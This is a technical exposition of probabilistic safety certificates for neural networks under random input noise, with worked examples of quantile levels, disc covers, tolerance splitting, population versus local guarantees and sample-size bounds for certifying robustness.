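Computing r̄(ε) exactly is infeasible for a realistic network, so a certificate relies on a certified lower bound r̂. If r̂ ≥ 0, then r̄(ε) ≥ r̂ ≥ 0, and a random output is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The buffer argument also holds with r̂ in place of r̄(ε), so the certificate remains valid under any error that lowers the margin by at most r̂. If r̂ is a valid bound only with a stated confidence, these conclusions hold with the same confidence.

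A negative r̂ does not establish whether a network meets the tolerance. For example, r̂ = −3 is a valid lower bound both for a network with level −2, which misses the tolerance, and for one with level 5, which meets it. Proving that a network misses the tolerance requires an upper bound on its level that is below zero.

In the MNIST experiment, Anderson and Sojoudi also computed lower bounds with the method of Weng and colleagues for the network with two layers of twenty neurons, using noise of radius 0.1 and ε = 0.001. These bounds averaged −42.09 over ten images, while Anderson and Sojoudi's own bounds averaged 10.25 over the same images. The results don't conflict, because the bounds from Weng and colleagues' method are far below the true levels.

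### Lower bounds from sets of outputs

Anderson and Sojoudi obtain their bounds from sets that contain most of the outputs. An ε-cover is a set C of possible output values with P(f(X) ∈ C) ≥ 1 − ε. Let

r̂(C) = inf { aᵀy + b : y ∈ C }

be the lowest margin in C. Their proposition is that r̂(C) ≤ r̄(ε) for every ε-cover C.

The proof takes two lines. Every output in C has a margin of at least r̂(C), so

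P(Z ≥ r̂(C)) ≥ P(f(X) ∈ C) ≥ 1 − ε.

This makes r̂(C) an admissible number, and no admissible number exceeds the level.

An ε-cover can leave out some unlikely outputs, so r̂(C) can be higher than the worst-case level r\*. It can even equal the probabilistic level r̄(ε). For example, if C is the set of all y with aᵀy + b ≥ r̄(ε), then C is an ε-cover by attainment, and its lowest margin is r̄(ε). However, constructing this cover requires knowing r̄(ε) in advance.

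In practice, one searches among sets of a simple shape, such as discs, which usually include points that the network never produces. These points can have very low margins. The lowest margin in a disc with centre c and radius ρ is aᵀc + b − ρ‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the length of a, whether or not the network can produce the point where it occurs. So r̂(C) can be negative even if the network is always safe.

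Anderson and Sojoudi show this with a network of two ReLU neurons, f(x) = (max(0, x₁), max(0, x₂)). The input is uniform on a diamond with corners (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1). The first coordinate is never negative, so the network leaves it unchanged. It raises every negative second coordinate to zero, which maps the lower half of the diamond onto the horizontal axis. The possible outputs form the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1). An output y is safe if its margin, y₂ + 0.5, is nonnegative. Since y₂ is never negative, the margin is always at least 0.5, and every output is safe. Half of the inputs give a margin of exactly 0.5, so the level is 0.5 at every tolerance below one half.

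The smallest disc that contains all the outputs has centre (1, 0) and radius 1. It includes the point (1, −1), where the margin is −0.5, so it fails to certify the network even though all the network's outputs are safe. Anderson and Sojoudi found the same with sampled outputs at ε = 0.1, where a substantial part of the smallest disc around the samples lay in the unsafe region.

A larger disc does better if its centre is higher. A disc with centre (1, c), where c ≥ 0, contains the whole triangle if its radius is √(1 + c²), and its lowest margin is then

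0.5 + c − √(1 + c²).

This bound is −0.5 at c = 0, zero at c = 0.75, where the radius is 1.25, and about 0.26 at c = 2. As c grows, the lower edge of the disc flattens along the base of the triangle, and the bound approaches the true level of 0.5 without reaching it. The best discs for certification are therefore very large and give almost no information about where the outputs are.

Anderson and Sojoudi balance the two aims by choosing the disc that maximises r̂(C) − λρ². The weight λ ≥ 0 determines how much a tight cover matters. With λ = 0.1, their method certified the ReLU network. If the disc must contain the whole triangle, this weight gives a centre near (1, 1.18), a radius of about 1.55 and a lowest margin of about 0.13.

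The weight also decided the outcome for the controller that loses links at random. Anderson and Sojoudi set the tolerance to 0.05 and drew 581 random patterns of lost links, the number that their theorem prescribes for a confidence of 0.99999. They simulated the system for each pattern and fitted discs to the resulting final states with three different weights:

| Weight λ on a tight cover | Certified lower bound r̂ | Certifies safety at ε = 0.05? |
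|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0058 | yes |
| 1 | 0.0054 | yes |
| 100 | −0.0061 | no |

All three runs used the same controller and noise, so they had the same level. If the first bound is valid, that level is at least 0.0058, and the bound in the last row is negative only because of the choice of disc. With a moderate weight (λ = 1), the disc was much tighter than with λ = 0, and the bound was only 0.0004 lower.

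The first bound also gives a buffer in physical units. If an unmodelled effect lowered the first coordinate of the final state by up to 0.0058, that coordinate would still be at least −0.05 with probability at least 0.95.

### Several constraints at once

Suppose an output must satisfy k linear constraints, with margins Z₁, …, Z_k. These constraints reduce to a single constraint on the joint margin Z = min(Z₁, …, Z_k). Anderson and Sojoudi use the joint margin to define the level for several constraints, and everything above about a single margin applies to it. In particular, the joint level is nonnegative exactly when a random output satisfies all k constraints at once with probability at least 1 − ε.

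The size of the joint level depends on how the constraints are scaled. Multiplying one constraint by ten can change which margin is smallest, but not the sign of the joint margin. If every constraint's weight vector has length one, a safe output's joint margin is its distance to the boundary of the safe set.

One can also certify the constraints separately and combine the results. Give constraint i its own tolerance εᵢ, so that the tolerances sum to ε, and let r̄ᵢ(εᵢ) be its level. Let m be the smallest of these levels. If the joint margin is below m, then at least one Zᵢ is below m and hence below its own level r̄ᵢ(εᵢ). This has probability at most εᵢ for each i, so

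P(Z < m) ≤ ε₁ + … + ε_k = ε.

The joint level at tolerance ε is therefore at least m. If all the separate levels are nonnegative, the output satisfies all the constraints with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds whether or not failures of different constraints are independent.

An engineer who forgets to split the tolerance among the rival classes will overstate the guarantee. For example, a digit classifier has nine rival classes for each image. If the engineer certifies the true class against each rival at a tolerance of 1 per cent, the tolerances add up to 9 per cent, so the true class is only guaranteed to score at least as high as all nine rivals with probability at least 0.91.

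The true probability of safety can be as low as 91 per cent. If each rival overtakes the true class on 1 per cent of the noise, and no two rivals do so on the same noise, the failures add up to 9 per cent. If the nine failures always occur together, the probability of failure is only 1 per cent. Independent failures would be close to the worst case, with a probability of safety of 0.99⁹, or about 0.914. The nine separate certificates are the same in all three cases, so we can't use them to determine which case holds.

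For a joint guarantee of 99 per cent, the engineer can certify each of the nine rivals at a tolerance of 0.01/9, or about 0.0011. Anderson and Sojoudi use equal shares, but the proof holds for any split of the 0.01. For an image of a 4 that looks like a 9, the engineer could allow 0.006 for the rival "9" and 0.0005 for each of the other eight.

Anderson and Sojoudi tried the equal split on the controller. They added the constraint that the first coordinate must not end above zero, which made the safe range −0.05 to 0. They certified each constraint at a tolerance of 0.025, with 1,217 samples each, and intersected the two covers. The intersection is an ε-cover for ε = 0.05, because any output outside it is outside at least one of the two covers. As before, the weights 0 and 1 gave a certificate and the weight 100 did not.

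Splitting takes many samples when there are many constraints, because each constraint gets a smaller tolerance and so needs more samples, and Anderson and Sojoudi's method draws a fresh set for each. The two constraints on the controller took 2,434 samples in total. Testing the joint margin directly would have taken no more than the original 581, because it is a single number for each sample and needs no split. It also avoids counting overlapping failures more than once. Splitting is still useful for methods that can only handle one linear constraint at a time, and the separate bounds can help an engineer find the constraint that most needs attention.

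## What the stated share is a share of

A certificate at tolerance ε guarantees that a random output is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. Anderson and Sojoudi describe this as the majority of possible outputs being safe "with respect to the distribution" of the input. The qualification is necessary because a network can meet a strict tolerance even when most of the outputs it can produce are unsafe. "Majority" is accurate only for tolerances below one half. At ε = 0.7, the certificate guarantees only a 0.3 probability of a safe output.

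### Probability and volume

The share in the certificate is a share of the outputs' probability, so it doesn't depend on how many different outputs are safe or how much of the output space they fill. The probability of a set C of outputs is P(f(X) ∈ C), the total probability of the inputs that the network maps into C. The resulting distribution over outputs is called the pushforward of the input distribution.

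The one-neuron network's outputs cover the interval from 0 to 0.01. Only those up to 0.0001 are safe, so 99 per cent of the interval is unsafe. But the network maps 99 per cent of the inputs to 0, so its failure probability is only 0.0099. Reversing the safety rule, so that outputs of at least 0.0001 are safe, makes 99 per cent of the interval safe but raises the failure probability to 0.9901.

Counting cases is just as misleading. Suppose a controller has ten links and loses each one independently with probability 0.2. There are 1,024 possible patterns of lost links. If the system is unsafe when four or more links are lost, 848 of those patterns, or 83 per cent, are unsafe. Their total probability is only 12 per cent, because the controller usually loses three links or fewer.

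The probability equals a share of the input volume when the noise is uniform, as it was in Anderson and Sojoudi's MNIST experiments. Zhao (2025), in the survey *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, describes the probability as the share of perturbations that leave the network's prediction unchanged, in the limit of infinitely many independent draws. Zhao also calls it, more loosely, the proportion of harmless points in the region of allowed perturbations. These two descriptions can differ a lot when the noise is not uniform. Suppose the input is a single number between −3 and 3, and the network fails whenever the input is more than 2 away from zero. The failures take up a third of the interval, so uniform noise causes a failure with probability 1/3. Standard normal noise, truncated to the same interval, causes one with probability of about 4 per cent.

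### Repeated use

Suppose a deployed network receives n inputs, each with distribution P. If its failure probability is p, the expected number of failures is np, which is at most nε when the certificate is valid. At a tolerance of ε = 0.001, a thousand inputs therefore produce at most one failure on average.

The actual number can be higher. If the inputs are independent and p is exactly 0.001, all thousand outputs are safe with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The network therefore fails at least once with probability 63 per cent, and at least twice with probability 26 per cent. In general, the probability of at least one failure in n independent uses is

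1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At p = 0.001, the probability of at least one failure passes one half at the 693rd use. To keep that probability to at most 1 per cent over a thousand uses, an engineer needs a failure probability of about one in 100,000 per use.

Whether a tolerance is strict depends on how often the system receives an input. Zhao distinguishes systems that respond to occasional demands, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, from systems that run continuously, such as flight control software. Engineers rate the first kind by the probability of failure per demand and the second by failures per unit of time. The tolerance ε limits the probability of failure per input, so it applies directly to the first kind. If a shutdown system has to act once a year and its failure probability is 0.001, it fails about once in a thousand years. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000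 an hour, and a classifier with the same failure probability misclassifies about 108 of them.

The gap between testing and use is even larger for language models. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas deployed models process billions a day. The randomness in their setting comes from the model sampling its answer, so each fixed query i has its own probability pᵢ of producing a harmful answer. The probability of at least one harmful answer to n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which reduces to the formula above when all the pᵢ are equal. This probability can be close to 1 even if every pᵢ is small. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test to the riskiest query in a large deployment. Their misuse forecasts from 900 queries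 to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time.

### Correlated inputs

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ requires independent inputs, but successive inputs are often correlated. For example, a smear on a lens affects every image until someone cleans the lens. Correlation changes how failures cluster, but their expected number is still np as long as each input has distribution P.

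Suppose that p = 0.001 and the noise takes a new, independent value every ten images. If the scene stays the same too, a thousand images contain only a hundred independent draws. The probability of at least one failure falls from 63 to about 10 per cent, but each failure lasts for ten images. If the noise never changes, the network fails on all thousand images with probability 0.001 and on none otherwise. Correlation can also spread failures out, which makes at least one failure more likely. Under any form of dependence, the probability of at least one failure in n uses is at most nε.

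Clustering matters for systems that rely on repetition to correct errors. Suppose a system acts on the majority verdict of three successive images, and each verdict is wrong with probability 0.001. If the noise is independent across images, the majority is wrong about three times in a million. If all three images have the same noise, the majority is wrong once in a thousand, as often as a single verdict. Running the same noisy image through the network again doesn't help either, because f is a fixed function and returns the same output.

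Anderson and Sojoudi warn that the test samples from which they compute their bound may be correlated in time. Even if the test samples are independent, the inputs in service may be correlated. The certificate then still limits the long-run average share of failures, but it gives no information about how many failures may occur in a row.

### One input or a whole population

The input distribution P can describe noise around a single input or a whole population of inputs, and the certificate means something different in each case. In Anderson and Sojoudi's classifier example, P describes noise around one fixed image x̄. A tolerance of 0.01 then allows failures on 1 per cent of the noise on that image, and the certificate doesn't apply to any other image. One can also draw x̄ from the population of images the classifier will be used on, then draw the noise. The definition of the level covers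 both cases because P can be any distribution.

The two-stage draw has a simple structure. Let p(x̄) be the local failure probability, which is the probability that noise on the clean input x̄ produces an unsafe output. The overall failure probability is its average over the population:

p = E[p(x̄)].

This rule is known in probability theory as the tower law, so Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, call the average probability of a correct prediction "tower robustness". Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, call it "global" robustness. They also let the distribution of the noise depend on the image, since a camera may be noisier in dark areas. Zhao calls the population average "total statistical robustness". Most research has dealt with single inputs. Of the fifteen entries in Zhao's overview of methods, ten measure the local probability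 and only two measure the population average.

These averages do not all count the same events as failures. Zhao counts a prediction as a failure if it differs from the prediction for the clean image, whereas Wang and colleagues, like Mu and Lim, compare it with the true label. If a classifier mislabels 3 per cent of clean images and never changes its prediction under noise, its overall failure probability is 0 by the first rule and 3 per cent by the second. The first rule also gives a failure probability of 0 to any classifier that assigns every image the same label.

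### Two networks with the same failure rate

Two very different networks can have the same overall failure probability of 1 per cent. Network A fails on 1 per cent of the noise around every input, while network B fails on 1 per cent of inputs whatever the noise and never fails on the rest.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall failure probability | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Share of inputs with local failure probability at most 0.001 | 0 | 0.99 |
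| Share of inputs with local failure probability at most 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Probability of a failure in 100 uses, with a new random input each time | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Probability of a failure in 100 uses of one random input, with fresh noise each time | 0.63 | 0.01 |

Suppose networks A and B each unlock a door by recognising faces. Network A occasionally rejects any given person, but a second attempt usually works. Network B permanently locks out one person in a hundred. A population-wide certificate at ε = 0.01 is valid for both.

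To distinguish them, one needs a statement with two probabilities, one inside the other:

P(p(x̄) ≤ κ) ≥ 1 − η.

The inner probability p(x̄) is over the noise on a fixed input, and the outer probability is over the choice of input. The statement means that at least a share 1 − η of inputs have a local failure probability of at most κ. Equivalently, by the relation between levels and failure probabilities, at least that share have a nonnegative local level at tolerance κ. Network A satisfies the statement with κ = 0.01 and η = 0, and Network B with κ = 0 and η = 0.01.

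*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) bases a training method on this nested statement. The method starts from the goal of minimising the share of inputs whose local failure probability exceeds a chosen tolerance. In tests of robustness to 99 per cent of the points in a small cube around each CIFAR-10 image, it beat every alternative by six percentage points.

Mu and Lim criticise the nested form because it is hard to interpret, the choice of κ has to be justified, and a larger κ inflates the reported share. For example, a network that fails on 10 per cent of the noise around every input gets a perfect score at κ = 0.1, although it is correct only 90 per cent of the time. They prefer the overall average, which doesn't require choosing κ. Their preference is reasonable for a system that receives a new input at every use, because the average determines how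 many failures to expect. But a user who depends on the same input every day may see frequent failures even when the average is good, so the nested statement is the relevant one for that user.

The two kinds of statement constrain each other. Let q be the share of inputs whose local failure probability exceeds κ. Each of these inputs has a local failure probability between κ and 1, and every other input has one between 0 and κ. Averaging over all inputs gives

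κq ≤ p ≤ κ(1 − q) + q.

Mu and Lim derive both inequalities, the left one from Markov's inequality, a standard bound on how often a nonnegative quantity can be large. If 5 per cent of inputs have a local failure probability above 0.01, the overall failure probability is between 0.0005 and about 0.06. Dividing the left inequality by κ gives q ≤ p/κ. An overall failure probability of at most 0.0001 therefore guarantees that no more than 1 per cent of inputs have a local failure probability above 1 per cent. A population-wide certificate can protect most individual inputs, but only at a much stricter tolerance.

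Mu and Lim used the inequality on the right to calculate a lower bound on the average probability of a correct prediction, with 10,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the highest lower bound was just over 90.6 per cent, for a network trained with the method of Robey and colleagues. The next highest was slightly above 80 per cent, for a network trained on adversarial examples. The lower bound can never exceed 1 − κ, so κ must be below 0.1 for the bound to be above 90 per cent. A bad choice of κ now weakens the guarantee instead of inflating it.

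Worst-case robustness also separates the two networks. Wang and colleagues prove that the worst-case share, meaning the share of inputs on which no allowed perturbation causes an error, is at most the average probability of a correct prediction. Both figures are 99 per cent for network B. For network A, the average probability is also 99 per cent, but the worst-case share is zero because every input has some allowed perturbation that causes an error. A large gap between the two figures therefore means that many inputs fail under some perturbations but not others. However, the worst-case share is as hard to compute as the worst-case level.

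### Stability for random pairs of inputs

Mangal and colleagues also wanted a property of the whole population, because they saw no principled way to choose the single inputs on which to test local robustness. For two independent draws X and X′ from the population and a fixed distance d, their condition on close pairs is

P(‖f(X′) − f(X)‖ ≤ k‖X′ − X‖, given that ‖X′ − X‖ ≤ d) ≥ 1 − ε.

The double bars denote distance, and k is a constant that limits how much the network may magnify the difference between two inputs. A function that satisfies the inequality for every pair is called Lipschitz continuous with constant k. Here the share is the proportion of close pairs that satisfy the inequality, with each pair weighted by how likely it is to occur.

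This property does not involve a safe set. The one-neuron network never magnifies a difference, so it satisfies the condition with k = 1 and ε = 0, although its failure probability is 0.0099. A network that returned the same unsafe output for every input would also satisfy it. To infer safety from stability, one must also know the margin at one of the two inputs. For a linear safety constraint whose weight vector has length one, the margins of a stable pair of outputs differ by at most kd, so if one output has a margin of at least kd, the other is safe.

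Conditioning on close pairs also gives extra weight to common inputs. Suppose 90 per cent of inputs belong to one tight cluster and 10 per cent to another, with the clusters far apart and any two inputs in the same cluster within distance d. Two independently drawn inputs both come from the large cluster with probability 0.81 and both from the small one with probability 0.01, so only 0.01/0.82, or about 1.2 per cent, of close pairs are in the small cluster. A network that violates the inequality for every pair in the small cluster still passes at ε = 0.02, even though it is unstable on a tenth of all inputs. A certificate based on the population-wide failure probability would give those inputs a weight of 10 per cent.

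To check the property, Mangal and colleagues propose combining two copies of the network into one that takes a pair of inputs. The algorithm works backwards from violations of the property to find a set of polyhedra that contains every violating pair. The polyhedra also contain pairs that satisfy the property, so the algorithm samples pairs from them to estimate the probability of a violation. The 2019 paper describes the method but reports no experiments.

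### Averages of levels

Researchers who measure local robustness usually test several inputs and average the results. Anderson and Sojoudi acknowledge that the level belongs to a single input, and say they average their bounds because this is standard practice. They call a positive average certified robustness "on average".

Such an average guarantees little. In one of their own results, for the MNIST network with two hidden layers of twenty neurons at noise radius 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the lower bounds average 1.71 over ten images, but only five of the images have a certificate. The other five have negative bounds, so the certified five must average more than 3.42. The average can also be negative when some images are certified. At ε = 0.1 it is −0.05, but four images have certificates.

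Averaging the exact levels would have the same defect. If two images are equally likely, and the margin is always 10 for the first and always −6 for the second, their local levels are 10 and −6 at every tolerance below 1, and the average is 2. The second image always fails, so the overall failure probability is one half, and at ε = 0.25 the population's level is −6. The average of 2 is not a valid bound for the second image or for the population, because the quantile of a mixture is not the average of the separate quantiles.

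Robey and colleagues also average quantiles over the data in their training objective, but their quantiles are of a loss, where lower is better. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, each image's quantile is 0 when the image meets its tolerance and 1 when it doesn't, so the average is the share of images that miss the tolerance. Margins have no such fixed limits, so one image with a very high level can outweigh several with negative levels.

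Local failure probabilities, unlike local levels, can safely be averaged because, by the tower law, their average is the overall failure probability. Anderson and Sojoudi remark that the probability of misclassification can be a more natural way to evaluate a model under random noise. The lowest local level is also a valid bound for the population, because if every image has a margin of at least m with probability 1 − ε, so does a randomly chosen image.

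The share of certified images also gives a valid bound. If the ten MNIST images were the whole population, the five certificates would limit the failure probability to 0.25 on half of the images, but they would not rule out failure every time on the other half. The overall failure probability against the chosen rival classes would then be at most 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.625, provided that all five certificates are correct. (Each is correct with confidence 0.99999, a separate probability that refers to the draw of the test samples.) The five certificates give no tighter guarantee, even though the average bound is positive. The true figure may be much lower, because a negative lower bound doesn't prove that an image misses the tolerance.

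## Certificates from samples: two different probabilities

The simplest certified lower bound on the level comes from testing the network on random inputs. The engineer draws N independent inputs from P, runs them through the network, computes the margins Z₁, …, Z_N and reports the smallest as r̂. This requires no knowledge of the network's weights. But r̂ depends on which inputs were drawn, so the certificate has a second probability besides the tolerance, the confidence 1 − δ. Anderson and Sojoudi set it at 0.99999 for their controller.

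### The smallest margin as a lower bound

Let q be the level r̄(ε) at a tolerance ε strictly between 0 and 1. The smallest margin is a valid lower bound unless it exceeds q, and it exceeds q only if all N margins do. Since P(Z ≤ q) is at least ε, a single margin exceeds q with probability at most 1 − ε. The draws are independent, so all N margins exceed q with probability at most (1 − ε)^N. If (1 − ε)^N ≤ δ, then r̂ ≤ r̄(ε) with probability at least 1 − δ. Solving for N gives

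N ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For small ε, the right-hand side is roughly ln(1/δ)/ε.

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the engineer needs 11,508 draws. Halving the tolerance ε roughly doubles this number, whereas raising the confidence by dividing δ by ten adds only about 2,300 draws. The number of draws doesn't depend on the number of pixels, the architecture or the shape of the input distribution.

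In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, Tempo and Dabbene (1997) derived explicit sample sizes of this kind for control systems with bounded uncertainty and found them much smaller than the classical ones.

Estimating the failure probability itself can take far more draws. In *Uncertain convex programs*, Calafiore and Campi (2005) describe a check that counts violations in a fresh sample and applies Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an observed share can stray from the true one. With this inequality, estimating the true share to within 0.001 with confidence 0.99999 requires about 6.1 million draws. The number is this large because the bound must also hold when the true share is near one half, where the observed share varies much more from sample to sample than it does near zero.

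### The price of fitted parameters

Anderson and Sojoudi take their sample size from scenario optimisation, a method that enforces a constraint on N random samples instead of requiring it to hold with high probability. Their theorem asks for

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + p),

where p is the number of parameters that the method fits to the samples. A disc in the plane has three parameters, two for its centre and one for its radius, which gives the 581 draws for the controller.

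The smallest margin also fits this scheme. It is the largest r with r ≤ Z_j for every sample j, so p = 1. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the theorem then requires 25,026 draws, more than twice as many as the direct argument. Anderson and Sojoudi used this approach in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020), a companion paper they later withdrew, where the smallest margin is the closed-form solution of a scenario problem.

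The excess comes from the simplified formula, not from scenario optimisation as such. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved a sharper bound. Write B(j) for the probability of at most j successes in N independent trials that each succeed with probability ε:

B(j) = Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, j.

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of N. If one fits d parameters by solving a convex optimisation problem with N sampled constraints, the probability that the solution violates more than a share ε of all possible constraints is at most B(d − 1). For d = 1 this bound is (1 − ε)^N, the same as in the direct argument.

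The number of parameters matters because it limits how many samples can determine the solution. Campi and Garatti call a sampled constraint a support constraint if removing it changes the solution, and a convex problem with d parameters has at most d of them. The smallest margin depends on a single sample, while the smallest disc around a cloud of points depends on two or three points at its edge. In one of their examples, the smallest disc around 1,650 random points in the plane contains at least 99 per cent of the probability, with confidence 0.99999. An earlier bound gives no guarantee for the same disc, because the confidence it yields is negative (−47.4).

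With the sharper bound, 324 draws would have been enough for each of the controller's discs, instead of 581. The safety certificate needs only 225. After that many draws, the smallest sampled margin is a valid lower bound with confidence 0.99999, and the disc's lowest margin can't exceed it because the disc contains all the sampled outputs. The larger numbers are needed only to show that the disc is also an ε-cover.

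The direct argument also shows that the controller's best bound, 0.0058, is valid with at least the stated confidence. This bound came from the run with no weight on a tight cover. Without that weight, a best disc may not exist, because ever larger discs can keep raising the bound. The scenario theorem assumes that the optimisation problem has a solution, but the direct argument doesn't need a best disc.

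### Reporting the k-th smallest margin

More testing can only lower the smallest margin. Suppose a network's failure probability is 0.0001, a tenth of the tolerance. The probability that all 11,508 draws are safe is then only 0.32, so the engineer usually fails to certify a network that is well within the tolerance. With 25,026 draws, the probability drops to 0.08.

The remedy is to report the k-th smallest margin for some k above 1. It exceeds the level q only if fewer than k of the N margins are at or below q. Each margin is at or below q with probability at least ε, so the probability that fewer than k are is at most B(k − 1). The k-th smallest margin is therefore a lower bound on q with confidence 1 − δ whenever B(k − 1) ≤ δ. Statisticians call such bounds tolerance limits, and Samuel Wilks worked out the sample sizes they require in the 1940s.

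With 25,026 draws and ε = 0.001, about 25 margins lie at or below the level on average if the margin has a continuous distribution. The probability that at most six do is B(6) = 5.9 × 10⁻⁶, and the probability that at most seven do is B(7) = 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. For δ = 10⁻⁵, the seventh smallest margin is therefore the largest that qualifies.

The table shows the gain for the network with failure probability 0.0001, at ε = 0.001. The last column gives the probability that the reported margin is nonnegative.

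| Draws | Reported margin | Guaranteed limit on the probability of an invalid bound | Probability of a safety certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,508 | smallest | 10⁻⁵ | 0.32 |
| 14,231 | second smallest | 10⁻⁵ | 0.58 |
| 25,026 | smallest | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.08 |
| 25,026 | seventh smallest | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.99 |

An engineer who draws 25,026 samples and reports the smallest margin gets far more confidence than required, but the resulting bound is lower than necessary.

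The k-th smallest margin is the minimum that remains after discarding the k − 1 lowest samples. *Chance-constrained optimization via randomization* similarly extends the theory of scenario problems to solutions found after removing some of the sampled constraints.

### When some of the samples fail

The k-th smallest margin is nonnegative exactly when at most k − 1 samples have negative margins. With 25,026 draws, the seventh smallest margin therefore certifies safety at ε = 0.001 if at most six samples fail.

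The standard exact bound on the failure probability, named after Clopper and Pearson, leads to the same decision. If K of the N samples fail, the bound is the value of p at which a network with failure probability p would produce K or fewer failures with probability exactly δ. With no failures, the equation is (1 − p)^N = δ, so the bound is 1 − δ^(1/N). For 25,026 draws and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives the following limits:

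- no failures: about 0.00046,
- six failures: about 0.00097,
- seven failures: about 0.00104.

The limit rises above the tolerance of 0.001 when the number of failures goes from six to seven, which is also when the seventh smallest margin becomes negative. Six failures in 25,026 draws is an observed share of 0.00024, about a quarter of the certified limit. The certified limit is higher because it has to hold with 99.999 per cent confidence.

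The Clopper–Pearson bound only limits the failure probability, whereas the k-th smallest margin also shows how large a buffer the certificate has.

### What the confidence refers to

The full guarantee has one probability inside another:

P_test( P(Z ≥ r̂) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is over the next input, with r̂ fixed, and the outer one is over the N test inputs that produced r̂. Anderson and Sojoudi point out that learning theory calls such guarantees "probably approximately correct". "Approximately" refers to the share ε of outputs that may fall below the bound, and "probably" refers to the chance δ that the test sample was misleading.

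The one-neuron network from the first section has the level −49 at ε = 0.005. With δ = 0.01, the engineer needs 919 draws. A single margin exceeds −49 with probability 0.995, so all 919 exceed it in about one test in a hundred. In those tests the engineer reports a bound that is too high, such as −48. A wrong certificate of safety is much rarer, because the network fails with probability 0.0099 and all 919 margins are nonnegative in only about one test in 9,000. A network that misses the tolerance by more is less likely to pass by luck, and δ is only an upper limit on that chance.

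Once the test is over, r̂ and the level are both fixed numbers, so the certificate is either true or false. It stays that way as long as the network and the input distribution don't change. A false certificate overstates the margin for that whole time, so δ is not the share of inputs on which the certificate fails.

The share of a laboratory's certificates that are false can be much higher than δ. For example, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 require 299 draws, and a network passes if all of them are safe. Of 1,000 networks tested, 900 might have a failure probability of 0.011, just above the tolerance, and the other 100 a failure probability of 0.001. A bad network passes with probability 0.037 and a good one with probability 0.74. The laboratory would therefore issue about 33 false certificates and 74 true ones, so almost a third would be false. The share is this high because most of the networks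 tested were bad, even though each bad one had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing.

Calculating the probability that a particular certificate is false requires an assumption about how common bad networks are before testing. In 2004, Zakrzewski assumed that every failure probability from 0 to 1 was equally plausible. After N safe draws, the probability that the true value exceeds ε is then (1 − ε)^(N+1), so his method needs 11,507 draws where the direct argument needs 11,508. Despite the similar numbers, his method gives the probability that a network is bad after it has passed the test, while the direct argument bounds the probability that a bad network passes. Zakrzewski called the uniform assumption very conservative, since it makes a network that fails 90 per cent of the time as plausible as one that almost never fails. In the laboratory example the assumption would have been too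 optimistic, because most of the networks were just outside the tolerance.

Some papers state only one of the two probabilities. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, treat the network as a black box and add normal noise to its test data. They define robustness as the smallest θ such that the mean squared error on the noisy data is at most θ with probability at least 1 − α. If the margin is minus the error, this smallest θ is −r̄(α). Their α is therefore a tolerance, although they describe θ as an upper bound at the "α confidence level".

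Levene and Harris approximate θ by random sampling, with α = 0.05, for noise levels σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They scale σ by the spread of each input feature. With noise on every pixel, the fitted curve for an MNIST classifier reaches twice the noise-free error at σ = 0.15. The curve for a breast cancer classifier reaches that point at σ = 0.30, and the curve for a heart disease classifier stays just below it even at σ = 1.

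These quantile estimates can fall above or below the true value. A certified upper bound would also need a δ. For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the largest error in 59 independent noisy runs gives such a bound, by the same argument as for the smallest margin. For bounds that hold at all 100 positive noise levels at once with 95 per cent confidence, 149 runs at each level are enough.

Levene and Harris bound an average over a whole test set. If the noise is independent across a thousand images, most of its random effects cancel in the average, so the 95 per cent quantile lies close to the mean. θ can therefore be low even if a few images have large errors in every run.

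### A guarantee with one probability

A single probability can also cover the randomness of both the test sample and the next input. If we draw N test inputs and then one more, all N + 1 margins come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be strictly lower than all the others. At most one of them can be, so the next margin falls below the smallest of the N test margins with probability at most 1/(N + 1).

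This guarantee needs only 999 draws to reach 0.001, compared with 11,508 for the nested guarantee with δ = 10⁻⁵, but it doesn't let one tell a typical test sample from a misleading one. For a continuous margin, let S be the share of inputs whose margins lie below the reported minimum. S varies from test to test, and with N draws it exceeds u with probability (1 − u)^N. Integrating this probability over u from 0 to 1 gives the average of S, which is 1/(N + 1). With 999 draws, S averages 0.001, but it exceeds 0.001 in 37 per cent of tests and 0.002 in 14 per cent.

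Calafiore and Campi prove the average form for convex scenario problems in general. If the problem has n parameters, the expected violation is at most n/(N + 1), which is 1/(N + 1) for the smallest margin. They then use Markov's inequality to derive a statement with two probabilities, which holds if N ≥ n/(εδ) − 1. For n = 1, ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this is almost 100 million draws. Calculating the probability of a bad sample directly needs far fewer draws, because an average carries little information about rare bad samples.

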